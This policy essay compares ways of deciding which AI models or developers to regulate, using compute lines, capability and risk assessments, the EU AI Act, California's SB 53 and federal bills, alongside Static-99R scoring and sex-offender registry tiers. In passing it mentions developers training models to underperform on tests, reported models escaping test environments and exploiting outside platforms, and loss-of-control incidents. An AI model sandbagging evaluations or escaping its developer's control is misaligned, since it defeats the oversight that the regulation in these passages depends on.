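These are separate complaints, and they call for different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the state should test what models can do. If the danger comes from the setting, the state should regulate how hospitals, banks and employers use AI, whatever the model. Newsom did not choose between them. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols, but he proposed no trigger of his own. Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has a compute threshold but much lighter duties. That suggests he could accept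 a crude trigger if the duties it imposed were lighter.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration chose it, and the first to do so was Grok 3 in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the category was meant for a handful of systems. Because of distillation and similar methods, two models with identical capabilities may also face different rules.

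Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, with a process for updating it. She would leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to separate laws about how people use AI. Her proposal addresses Newsom's two complaints more cleanly than his own message did, because each kind of harm gets its own trigger.

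But a definition that follows the frontier can end up measuring a model's rank among its contemporaries. Suppose this year's best models can help someone build a weapon. Next year a dozen cheaper models may be able to do the same, but a law limited to the most advanced systems would not cover them once the frontier had moved on. Maldonado's focus on relevant capabilities would avoid this problem, but she also wants the category to stay small, which would be impossible once dangerous capabilities became common.

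### Scoring a person with Static-99R

Registries show how assessment works when officials do it thousands of times. Static-99R is an actuarial instrument, a scoring sheet used to estimate a person's chance of reoffending from known facts about them. It has ten items, and *Static-99R Coding Rules* (Phenix, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) takes almost a hundred pages to explain how to score them.

The table applies the items to an invented man. He is 33 and about to leave prison after a conviction for sexually assaulting a woman he had never met. He once lived with a girlfriend for three years. He also has earlier convictions for assault and theft from separate court cases.

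| Item | Possible points | The invented man |
|---|---|---|
| Age at release | 18 to 34: 1; 35 to 39: 0; 40 to 59: −1; 60 or over: −3 | 1 |
| Has never lived with an intimate partner for two years | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the current sex offence | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Earlier sex offences, by number of charges and convictions | 0 to 3 | 0 |
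| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Any conviction for a non-contact sex offence, such as indecent exposure | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Any victim unrelated to him | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Any male victim | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | −3 to 12 | **4** |

The evaluator then converts the total into a risk level. Scores of −3 and −2 mean very low risk, −1 and 0 below average, 1 to 3 average, 4 and 5 above average, and 6 or more well above average. The well above average level puts a person in California's lifetime tier. The invented man's total puts him in the above average level.

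The label is a poor guide to how likely he is to offend again. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators’ Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives the reoffending rates for each score. In ordinary correctional samples, men with his score of 4 have a predicted 9.2% chance of a new sexual charge or conviction within five years and 13.9% within ten, with a projected 17.2% over twenty. About 74% of offenders score lower than he does and 15% score higher, but most men with his score will not face another sexual charge.

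If he had left prison at 41 with the same record, his total would be 2, which is average, and his five-year rate would be 4.6%. If he had left at 60, his total would be 0 and his rate 2.2%. His federal tier would be the same at all three ages.

The strongest evidence for assessment is the scale's lowest level, which Phenix and colleagues define as men whose rate of sexual reoffending is generally indistinguishable from the rate of sexual offending among offenders with no known sex offence. By the workbook's figures, nearly 6% of sex offenders score that low. A registry meant to prevent future sex crimes has no more reason to cover these men than to cover burglars. The developers left the scale's planned top level empty because they could not identify any group virtually certain to reoffend.

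Risk also falls with time. Phenix and colleagues report that it roughly halves for every five years a man spends in the community without a new sex offence. His score stays the same, but evaluators can use a chart or calculator to reinterpret it to account for that time. Helmus and colleagues add that a new conviction for a non-sexual crime, such as theft, sets a man back about 3.3 years on that chart but doesn't erase all his progress. A registry could use the same method to shorten or lighten a person's duties over time.

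Scorers have to follow the manual even when the result seems silly. A priest who has never lived with a partner gets a point for it, because researchers scored the original samples that way and the published rates depend on consistent scoring. Completing treatment does not change the score. Other relevant facts, such as a stated intention to harm someone or a serious illness, go elsewhere in the evaluator's report.

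Most of the ten items in Static-99R are facts from a criminal record, as easy to check as the conviction that triggers registration under SORNA. An assessed trigger can therefore keep much of the predictability of a fixed one. Researchers chose and weighted the items by how well they predict reoffending, whereas a legislature ranks offences largely by seriousness. Even so, Static-99R predicts reoffending with only moderate accuracy.

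It also cannot cover everyone on a registry. Phenix and colleagues rule out its use for women, and for men whose only offence is possessing or distributing child pornography. According to Public.Law's *Sex Offender Risk Assessment Methodology*, Oregon's Psychiatric Security Review Board uses it for the adult men under its jurisdiction but assesses women with a different instrument and a separate expert evaluation. The same rule treats scores up to 3 as low risk, 4 and 5 as moderate, and 6 or more as high, so a man whom the manual calls average is low risk in Oregon. Research can supply the rates, but the state has to decide how much risk justifies a heavier duty.

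### Who sets the level in New York

In New York, the Board of Examiners of Sex Offenders recommends an offender's risk level and a judge decides it after a hearing, so the score alone does not determine the outcome.

The board assigns points to offenders under its own guidelines. The statute in LegalFix's *Board of Examiners of Sex Offenders* (2019) requires these guidelines to reflect factors such as whether the offender behaved repetitively and compulsively, whether the victim was a child, and the offender's age at the first sex offence. In one case published by the New York State courts, the board recommended level two for a man with 85 points, including 25 for sexual intercourse with the victim, 20 for the duration of the offending and 20 for the victim's age.

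The guidelines also contain fixed triggers. A decision on FindLaw describes four "overrides" that lead to a presumptive level three regardless of points, including an earlier felony conviction for a sex crime. A New York State Senate bill proposed requiring the board to use validated instruments and re-test them periodically.

The registrant has substantial rights at the hearing, which are listed in the New York State Senate's *Judicial determination*. The court must send the registrant the board's recommendation, and any reasons the board gave, at least 20 days beforehand. A registrant who cannot afford a lawyer gets one. The prosecutor has to prove the facts behind the proposed level by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. The judge may consider reliable hearsay, and neither side can reopen facts established at trial or in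 a guilty plea. Both sides can appeal.

The man in the Connecticut case wanted this hearing and did not get it. In New York a person's dangerousness does make a legal difference. For example, the state's public internet directory lists only people at levels two and three. The legislature strengthened the procedure in 1999, after a federal court found that the original version violated due process.

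Judge Cannataro considered how far those rights extend in *The People v. Darryl Watts*, a 2024 decision of the state's highest court. Watts had severe schizophrenia, and his lawyer argued that he could not understand the hearing. The court held that the hearing could go ahead anyway, because Watts had a lawyer, the prosecutor carried a heavy burden of proof, and registrants can ask every year for a new level. Postponing such hearings indefinitely would also leave some dangerous people without a level, and therefore missing from the online directory.

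A conviction triggers obligations at once, but any trigger that depends on an assessment needs a rule for cases still waiting for one. The trial court gave Watts a provisional level two. An AI law would have to decide whether a developer may release a model before its evaluation is finished.

### Assessing a model

AI assessors have no ten-item sheet, because nobody has records of thousands of earlier models and the harm that followed. They have to reason forwards from what a model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) and other work on the subject describe much the same steps for doing this, which an invented example can illustrate.

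**Threat scenario.** The assessors first describe who might cause harm and how. Suppose they worry about criminals breaking into hospital networks and demanding a ransom. They list what the criminals would have to do, such as finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and moving through the network. They estimate that without the new model, 100 groups try this each year and 2% succeed, with average damage of $50 million.

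**Capability tests.** Next they test whether the model can carry out or help with each stage. Some tests are standard sets of problems. In others, known as red teaming, specialists act as attackers. Raman and colleagues stress comparing the results with a suitable base case, which here is what the same criminals could do with existing tools. Suppose the tests suggest that the model would raise a group's chance of success from 2% to 5%.

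**Safeguards.** The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests, and may monitor accounts and close suspicious ones. Testers try to get past these safeguards. Suppose they conclude that four in five groups would fail to do so.

**Remaining risk.** The assessors then combine the estimates. Twenty groups get the model's help and succeed 5% of the time, which makes one attack a year. The other 80 succeed 2% of the time, which makes 1.6. The total is 2.6 attacks a year, 0.6 more than without the model's help, and the increase adds about $30 million in damage a year. If the developer instead let anyone download the model and remove its safeguards, all 100 groups could use it, which would add three attacks and $150 million in damage a year.

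The model has the same capabilities in both cases, but the risk is five times as great in the second. A compute threshold misses this difference entirely, and a capability test misses part of it. Each input is also partly a guess, so Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds as ways of acting on such an assessment. Regulators in many safety-critical industries already set risk thresholds. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat an annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one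 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better in principle because they apply directly to what society is trying to limit. They also make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing how large it is. However, estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on the capability thresholds. They add that regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is too much.

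The hospital example shows how the conversion works. Suppose a regulator allows no more than $50 million a year in added damage, which is one extra attack. If safeguards stop all but 20 of the 100 groups, the model reaches that limit when it raises their chance of success by five percentage points, to 7%. If anyone can download the model, all 100 groups benefit, and a rise of one point, to 3%, is enough. The regulator could write two capability thresholds, 7% for a model behind safeguards and 3% for one that anyone can download. The invented model, at 5%, could be sold behind safeguards but not released for download. Testers would only have to measure the success rate, because the regulator would have built the harder estimates into the rule once, when writing it.

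Companies already use capability thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Koessler and colleagues cite, links particular capabilities to particular safety measures. The company applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tests had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with tighter controls on weapons-related answers and stronger security against theft of the model's parameters.

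Anthropic's approach reverses New York's burden of proof. In New York, the prosecutor has to prove the case for a higher risk level, so doubt about the facts favours the registrant. With Opus 4, doubt led Anthropic to apply heavier safeguards. The difference is reasonable, because people can lose a home or a job when their danger is overstated, while overstating a model's danger mostly costs the company money and causes its customers some inconvenience. But Anthropic also chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and no outsider had a right to a hearing. SB 53 gives such policies some legal force, although developers still write them.

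### Europe's "high-risk" list

The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Apart from safety components in regulated products, it defines that class mostly by listing uses rather than by assessing risk. The listed uses include sorting job applications, marking exams, judging whether someone qualifies for credit, and several tasks in policing and border control. Koessler and colleagues note that the Act does not define its risk categories by the likelihood and severity of harm, so the boundaries of those categories are not risk thresholds as their paper uses the term.

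The list works much like a schedule of registrable offences. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can see from the list that its product is covered, whether or not the software ranks people fairly. This addresses Newsom's complaint about deployment, since the duties depend on where a model is used and not on its size. But the list is still a fixed trigger, and it can cover harmless products that fall under a listed heading.

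Article 6(3), as the EU adopted it in 2024, provides a way out through assessment. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
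- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work for a later assessment.

Software that only converts job applications into a standard format could qualify. A system that profiles individuals never can.

The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market and show the document to national authorities if they ask. Under Article 49(2) of the 2024 text, it also had to register the system in an EU database, so that authorities could see which companies had exempted themselves. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would end the registration requirement but keep the duty to document.

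Registration matters more here than in a system like New York's, where a court reviews every case. A provider that has misjudged its product, or avoids examining it closely, can leave the high-risk class without anyone else reviewing the decision. If authorities can ask for the document but have no list of who has written one, they will mostly find mistakes after someone complains.

### Assessing without testing everything

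The usual objection to assessed risk is that developers release too many models to assess each one fully. The Transformer article's warning about thousands of pointless evaluations applies to any law that starts by requiring such assessments.

Few supporters of assessment want that, however, and their argument allows for a first screen that takes little work. In registries, the conviction serves as that screen. An evaluator can then score Static-99R largely from existing files, and the expensive hearing comes last. Phenix and colleagues describe their instrument as a baseline and as one component of a fuller report.

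Training compute could be the screen for AI. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because the two can supplement each other. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI risk well.

The disagreement is then about which screen to use. Cohere suggests counting how many people a model may affect, but Transformer objects that measures such as user numbers are often available only after release, which is too late to prevent the first harm. Training compute is known earlier, but it excludes the computation used to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a model trained below a threshold may match those above it if its users use enough computation on each answer. Regulators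 could count that computation too, but the total would depend on how customers used the model, which its developer cannot know in advance.

A short set of standard capability tests would avoid that difficulty if testers gave the model as much computation per answer as a determined user could afford. Developers already run many such tests to advertise their models, so the extra cost might be small. But the tests would bring back the risk that developers train their models to underperform.

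## The case for a fixed entry line followed by assessment

Many supporters of either trigger could accept a two-stage law. A fixed threshold would determine which developers' models officials examine, and an assessment would then determine those developers' obligations.

A legislature still has to decide who does the assessing, who wins when the evidence is unclear, and what officials can do about a dangerous model below the entry line. The EU's AI Act has provisions for all three, mostly in two articles and an annex.

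### The European procedure

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU has some basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, guard the model against theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. Articles 51 and 52 set out how a model is classified as having systemic risk.

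Under Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The legal category therefore depends on what a model can do, and compute is only evidence of that. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

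The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows its total long before training ends, so it can send the notice before there is a model to test. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, it can designate the model on its own initiative.

Under Article 52(2), a provider can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a badly designed model has a reasonable case if tests show that the model does worse than ones anyone can download free. A company whose model is powerful but whose staff watch closely for misuse probably has a weaker case, since the article refers to characteristics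 of the model. The Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support, and nothing in Article 52 suspends the heavier duties while it decides.

No provider is publicly known to have rebutted the presumption. This is weak evidence that rebuttal is hard, because the duties have applied to new models only since August 2025 and the Commission could not fine anyone under them until August 2026. A successful rebuttal might also leave little trace, since the public list required by Article 52(6) covers only models classified as having systemic risk. Leading developers also have little reason to try, because they would have to argue that their flagship model falls short of the state of the art while telling customers that it doesn't.

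Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate models that the presumption misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Three of these concern how the provider built the model: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the compute used, which officials can also estimate from cost, time or energy. Another is the kind of input and output, such as biological sequences. The Commission also considers test results, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use. The last two criteria are the model's number of registered end users and its reach among businesses. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

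Apart from that figure, Annex XIII has no weights or minimum scores, so two officials could reach different conclusions from the same file. It looks more like the list of factors New York's courts weigh than like Static-99R. It does meet Cohere's demand that regulators count how many people a model affects, but only after release.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. It must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The six-month wait is much shorter than the one Minnesota sets for registrants who want a new assessment, which makes sense because how a model compares with the state of the art can change within months.

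The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. California reserved this power for its legislature. The EU can therefore correct a bad threshold sooner, but developers can be less sure that the threshold will stay the same.

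The two-stage description fits the European law only partly. The Commission's assessment determines whether a model is covered, and every covered provider has the same list of duties. How much work those duties involve depends on the risks the provider finds, so the regulated company controls much of the second stage.

### How California reformed its registry

In 2017 California passed SB 384, which restructured its sex offender registry along similar lines, with tiers from 2021. Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, co-wrote the law. A conviction still puts someone on the registry, and the offence usually sets the tier. Broadly, the 10-year tier covers the listed misdemeanours and less serious felonies, and the 20-year tier covers felonies that the state classes as serious or violent, unless they are grave enough for lifetime registration.

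Besides putting the highest scorers in the lifetime tier at release, assessment can help decide, years later, whether a person leaves the registry.

Under the Penal Code, people in the first two tiers can petition a court once they have served their minimum term. The local police check whether they qualify, and the prosecutor has 60 days to ask for a hearing. If the prosecutor does not, the court grants the petition if the person has kept up registration, faces no pending charges and is no longer in custody or under supervision. Nobody assesses the person's risk in those cases, so the state pays for an assessment only when someone contests the petition.

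At a hearing, the judge decides whether continued registration would significantly enhance community safety. The judge considers the facts of the crime, the number and age of the victims, whether any was a stranger, the person's behaviour before and since, any completed treatment, and current risk scores. In *People v. Thai* (2023), a California appeal court held that prosecutors must show a present likelihood of reoffending, and that the seriousness of an old crime is not enough by itself. A judge who refuses a petition sets a wait of one to five years before the person can petition again.

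The reform also lets people who are in the lifetime tier only because of a high score petition after 20 years without a serious new conviction. Most people placed there because of their offence cannot petition at all. This fits the evidence that risk falls the longer a person goes without reoffending, which a score given at release cannot reflect.

The AI Act lets a provider argue at the start that it should not be covered. Under California's SB 384, a registrant has to spend at least ten years on the registry before asking to be removed, though the state then has to justify keeping him. For a person who was harmless all along, that wait makes the Californian arrangement much worse, regardless of who carries the burden of proof at the end.

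### What California may change in its AI law

SB 53 already has a fixed line followed by an assessment, although developers do the assessing. An early version of the bill mostly required them to publish safety protocols. A California Assembly committee then added requirements to include capability thresholds in those protocols and to disclose when a model exceeds one and what the developer did about it. The enacted law keeps the idea by requiring large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. It lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

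Governor Newsom reopened the law on 18 September 2026. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited attempts to use AI to make bioweapons and AI agents that had hacked other companies. It told the state's Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on four possible amendments:

- placing independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state certifies to check AI for safety risks, inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers;
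- having such bodies verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- widening the incidents that companies must report to include losses of control.

All four concern what covered companies owe. The order asked for nothing on which companies the law should cover.

The agency's review, published on 18 November, addressed that question anyway. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects reactions, including one from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. AVERI agreed with the review that a company investing heavily in AI research and development should count as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, praised the review for "fixing scoping in existing state laws".

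The change would close a gap in SB 53. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model above 10^26 operations and sells nothing. It may have one of the most capable models in the world, but it is exempt from the extra duties of a large frontier developer because it has no revenue. A test based on research spending would cover it. AVERI's wording leaves open whether a company that meets the spending test must also have crossed the compute line. If it must, the change would only repair the revenue test, but if not, California would have a second trigger that does not depend on any single model's compute.

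The official summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), is much broader. It proposes that the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and require independent testing through training, development and deployment. Taken literally, this would cover a three-person start-up that fine-tunes other people's models. Most of the other proposals concern powerful systems. They include the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A law will have to say which companies the standards bind. If it binds all AI companies, it will give up the main advantage of a fixed line, which is that most businesses can ignore it.

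Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, plans to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. Much of the second stage is still undecided. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted in the same collection of reactions that the review leaves the legislature to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them.

### Anthropic's draft and the bills in Congress

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft reportedly sets the threshold for large developers at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to that lower threshold. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator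 as long as the fee did not depend on the result. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that evaluators who found a severe risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

The government could then block a model only in narrow circumstances. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and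 incident reporting.

This is a risk threshold in the sense that Koessler and colleagues use, with a stated size of harm, but the word "imminent" restricts it more than the dollar figure does. Tests before release can show that a model would help someone attack a power grid, but they can seldom show that anybody is about to do it. A strict reading would therefore let the government act once a plot was under way, but not when testers had found only the capability.

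Safety advocates objected to the draft mainly because of its second stage. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, complained that the draft set no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and made models much harder to block. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had promoted openly since June, but conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. As Stanciuc describes it, that promise addresses the conflict with state law but not the objections about evaluators and blocking. In early December, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had since set out a five-part plan for legislation.

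Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill uses the same 10^26 line as the states, but officials could adjust the figure by rule, much as the Commission can in Europe. Duties would grow with the developer's size. Large developers would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed verifiers to assess them continually. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill recognises "that not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". But because the tiers depend on size, fixed facts would determine both which developers are covered and much of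 what they must do. The verifiers' findings would matter only for companies already in the top tier.

Trahan outlined a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and makes federal law a minimum that states can exceed. Two other proposals followed: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from House members Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff.

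According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department that runs evaluations and can block dangerous models, but they differ in how they would assess a model. MONITOR would require official approval before any covered model's release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies, test models even before internal use, and hold them to federal safety standards. FRONTIER would rely on private verifiers and set no binding federal standards. Only SAFE has formal support from both parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for several generations of models to appear.

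### Covering the company and not the model

A compute threshold applies to a single training run, but much of the danger may come from the company doing the training. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made this argument in a June 2025 Carnegie paper on entity-based regulation, which selects companies to cover based on facts about the companies themselves. They prefer a trigger something like a developer's total spending on AI research and development. Once a company is covered, its duties concern how it manages risk across everything it does.

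Suppose a company builds a model for its own researchers, uses it to write the code for the next one, and never sells either. A law that applies when a company releases a model might never apply to either model. The company could also stay under a per-model threshold by building its product from several smaller models that work together. Thieves could steal its research methods, which are not part of any one model. A spending test would cover the company in all three cases, and one set of security rules could address them all.

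The incidents behind California's review make the argument more pressing. The governor's announcement refers to dozens of cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and a rule that takes effect only on release would come too late for them. California already goes partway towards covering companies, because SB 53's definition of a frontier developer can apply before training is finished, and a test based on research spending would go further.

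Sex offender registries have always worked this way. A conviction for one act places duties on the person for years, wherever he lives and whatever he does next.

A company-based line misses a small developer that makes a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling someone else's. It can also bring in a carmaker or a bank that spends billions on AI without building anything near the frontier. Bommasani and colleagues raised the same problem about counting employees. Research spending is also harder to verify than compute, because companies have some freedom in how they classify engineers' salaries. A legislature could let either test bring a company in, which would cover both a large company with modest models and a small company with a huge one. That would miss fewer developers but bring in more irrelevant companies, so it makes sense only if the first duties are light.

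### Who has to prove it

Two-stage laws can look alike and still treat doubt in opposite ways. If testers report a 40% chance that a new model could give criminals serious help with a cyberattack, and further tests do not settle the matter, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

| Procedure | Who has to make the case | Likely result if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| EU, model above 10^25 FLOP | The provider, to escape the presumption | Heavier duties stay |
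| EU, designation of a model below the line | The Commission | No heavier duties |
| MONITOR Act | The developer, to win approval | No release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department, in court | No block |
| New York registry, risk level | The prosecutor | The lower level |
| California registry, contested petition | The prosecutor | The person leaves |

In the two EU rows, the same uncertain evidence leaves one model covered and the other not covered, only because their developers used different amounts of compute. That is defensible when compute is some indication of danger, since the covered model's higher compute is then evidence against it. The defence gets weaker as efficient training allows models below the line to match those above it.

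Putting the burden of proof on developers is practical because they have the model, the training records and the staff. An official who had to prove danger would depend on their cooperation. The burden also gives developers a reason to run good tests, whereas they would gain by running fewer if doubt counted in their favour. Registrants are in nearly the opposite position, because the state holds their criminal records and employs the evaluators, and a poor defendant cannot easily pay for expert evidence that he is harmless.

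A developer that fails to rebut Europe's presumption has to test its model and report on it, but one that fails to win approval under MONITOR cannot release its model at all. Requiring proof of safety is a modest demand in Europe but a very strong one under MONITOR, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help a criminal. A licensing law would need to specify how much evidence is enough.

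### What two stages cost and what they catch

An invented example shows what a legislature gains by filtering models by compute before assessing them. Suppose developers train 1,000 models a year, and 30 exceed the compute line. Five of the 1,000 are dangerous, and four of those five exceed the line. Checking a model's compute costs $1,000, and a full assessment costs $2 million. The assessment catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

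| Design | Yearly cost of checking | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models under heavy duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line alone | $1 million | 4 | 26 |
| Assess everything | $2 billion | 4.5 | about 100 |
| Line, then assessment | $61 million | 3.6 | 2.6 |

With these figures, the filter cuts the cost by about 97%, and the assessment spares nine in ten of the harmless models that the line brings in. But the combination catches fewer dangerous models than either method alone, because a model has to get past both. The share caught is the share of dangerous models above the line multiplied by the share of those that the assessment detects:

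0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The assessment stage makes the law fairer and cheaper to comply with, but it also reduces safety somewhat. A developer that persuades an assessor its dangerous model is harmless escapes duties that the entry line alone would have imposed. This is a reason to keep some basic duties, such as incident reporting, for every model above the line, whatever the assessment finds.

A serious assessment can also take months, and Europe's two-week deadline applies only to the notice. Making a developer wait for the result means it loses sales, while letting it go ahead leaves the public bearing the risk in the meantime. An AI law could adapt New York's provisional levels by allowing release to a small number of identified customers until the assessors finish.

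### Models below the line

Better tests cannot make up for a badly placed entry line, because models below it are never assessed. In the invented example, one in five dangerous models falls below the line, so perfect tests would raise the share caught only from 72% to 80%. Officials could instead keep the existing tests and gain the power to designate models below the line for assessment. If they spotted half the dangerous ones, the share caught would rise by 9 percentage points (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9) to 81%, slightly more than with perfect tests.

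Europe has such a power. California legislators removed something close to it, the Attorney General's authority to adjust the definition of a covered developer. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be the most dangerous on the market, the state could not bring its developer under SB 53 without new legislation. The power to adjust thresholds in the July FRONTIER Act would help only partly, because lowering the threshold to cover one small model would also cover every other model of its size.

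Designation requires officials to know that the model exists and have some reason to worry about it. Article 52 also formally obliges a provider to notify the Commission if its model matches the most advanced ones despite using less than 10^25 operations in training. But a provider that would rather not be covered has little reason to run the tests that would show this, so the Commission has to rely on its scientific panel, published test results, complaints and incidents. Most of these become available only after release, when people may already have downloaded copies that the provider cannot recall.

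The European power is also limited to general-purpose models, those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but a narrow tool for designing molecules, like the one that found chemical weapons agents in under six hours, would probably not count as general-purpose. In that case the Commission could not designate it, however dangerous it was. A legislature that wants to cover such tools needs either a separate entry line for them, as President Biden's order had, or rules for the laboratories that turn a design into a physical substance.

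## How well fixed triggers track danger

Researchers can check whether a conviction tracks danger by taking people who left prison years ago, working out which federal tier each would fall into, and looking for new arrests. AI has no comparable record, so researchers working on compute thresholds mostly study how closely compute tracks capability rather than danger itself.

### Federal tiers and later arrests

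Zgoba and colleagues ran this check on 1,789 adults who left prison in Minnesota, New Jersey, Florida and South Carolina between 1990 and 2004. Congress created the federal tiers only in 2006, so the researchers assigned them afterwards. They matched each offence to a tier using the state's criminal code and the victim's age, then adjusted the tier if the file showed repeated sexual offences, a young victim or the use of force. They also scored Static-99R where the files allowed it, and compared the tiers and scores with the states' own categories.

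Police rearrested 5.1% of the sample for a new sexual crime within five years and 10.3% within ten. The researchers suspect the rate doubled because parole and other supervision held it down at first.

The federal tiers ranked these people's risk poorly. Those in tier II reoffended more often than those in tier III, and over ten years people in higher federal tiers had significantly lower odds of a new arrest. People in higher state tiers had significantly higher odds, the expected direction if tiers track risk. Tier II offenders also had higher average scores than tier III offenders on the actuarial instruments and made up more of the top scorers. Static-99R and similar scores consistently predicted reoffending better than the federal tiers did.

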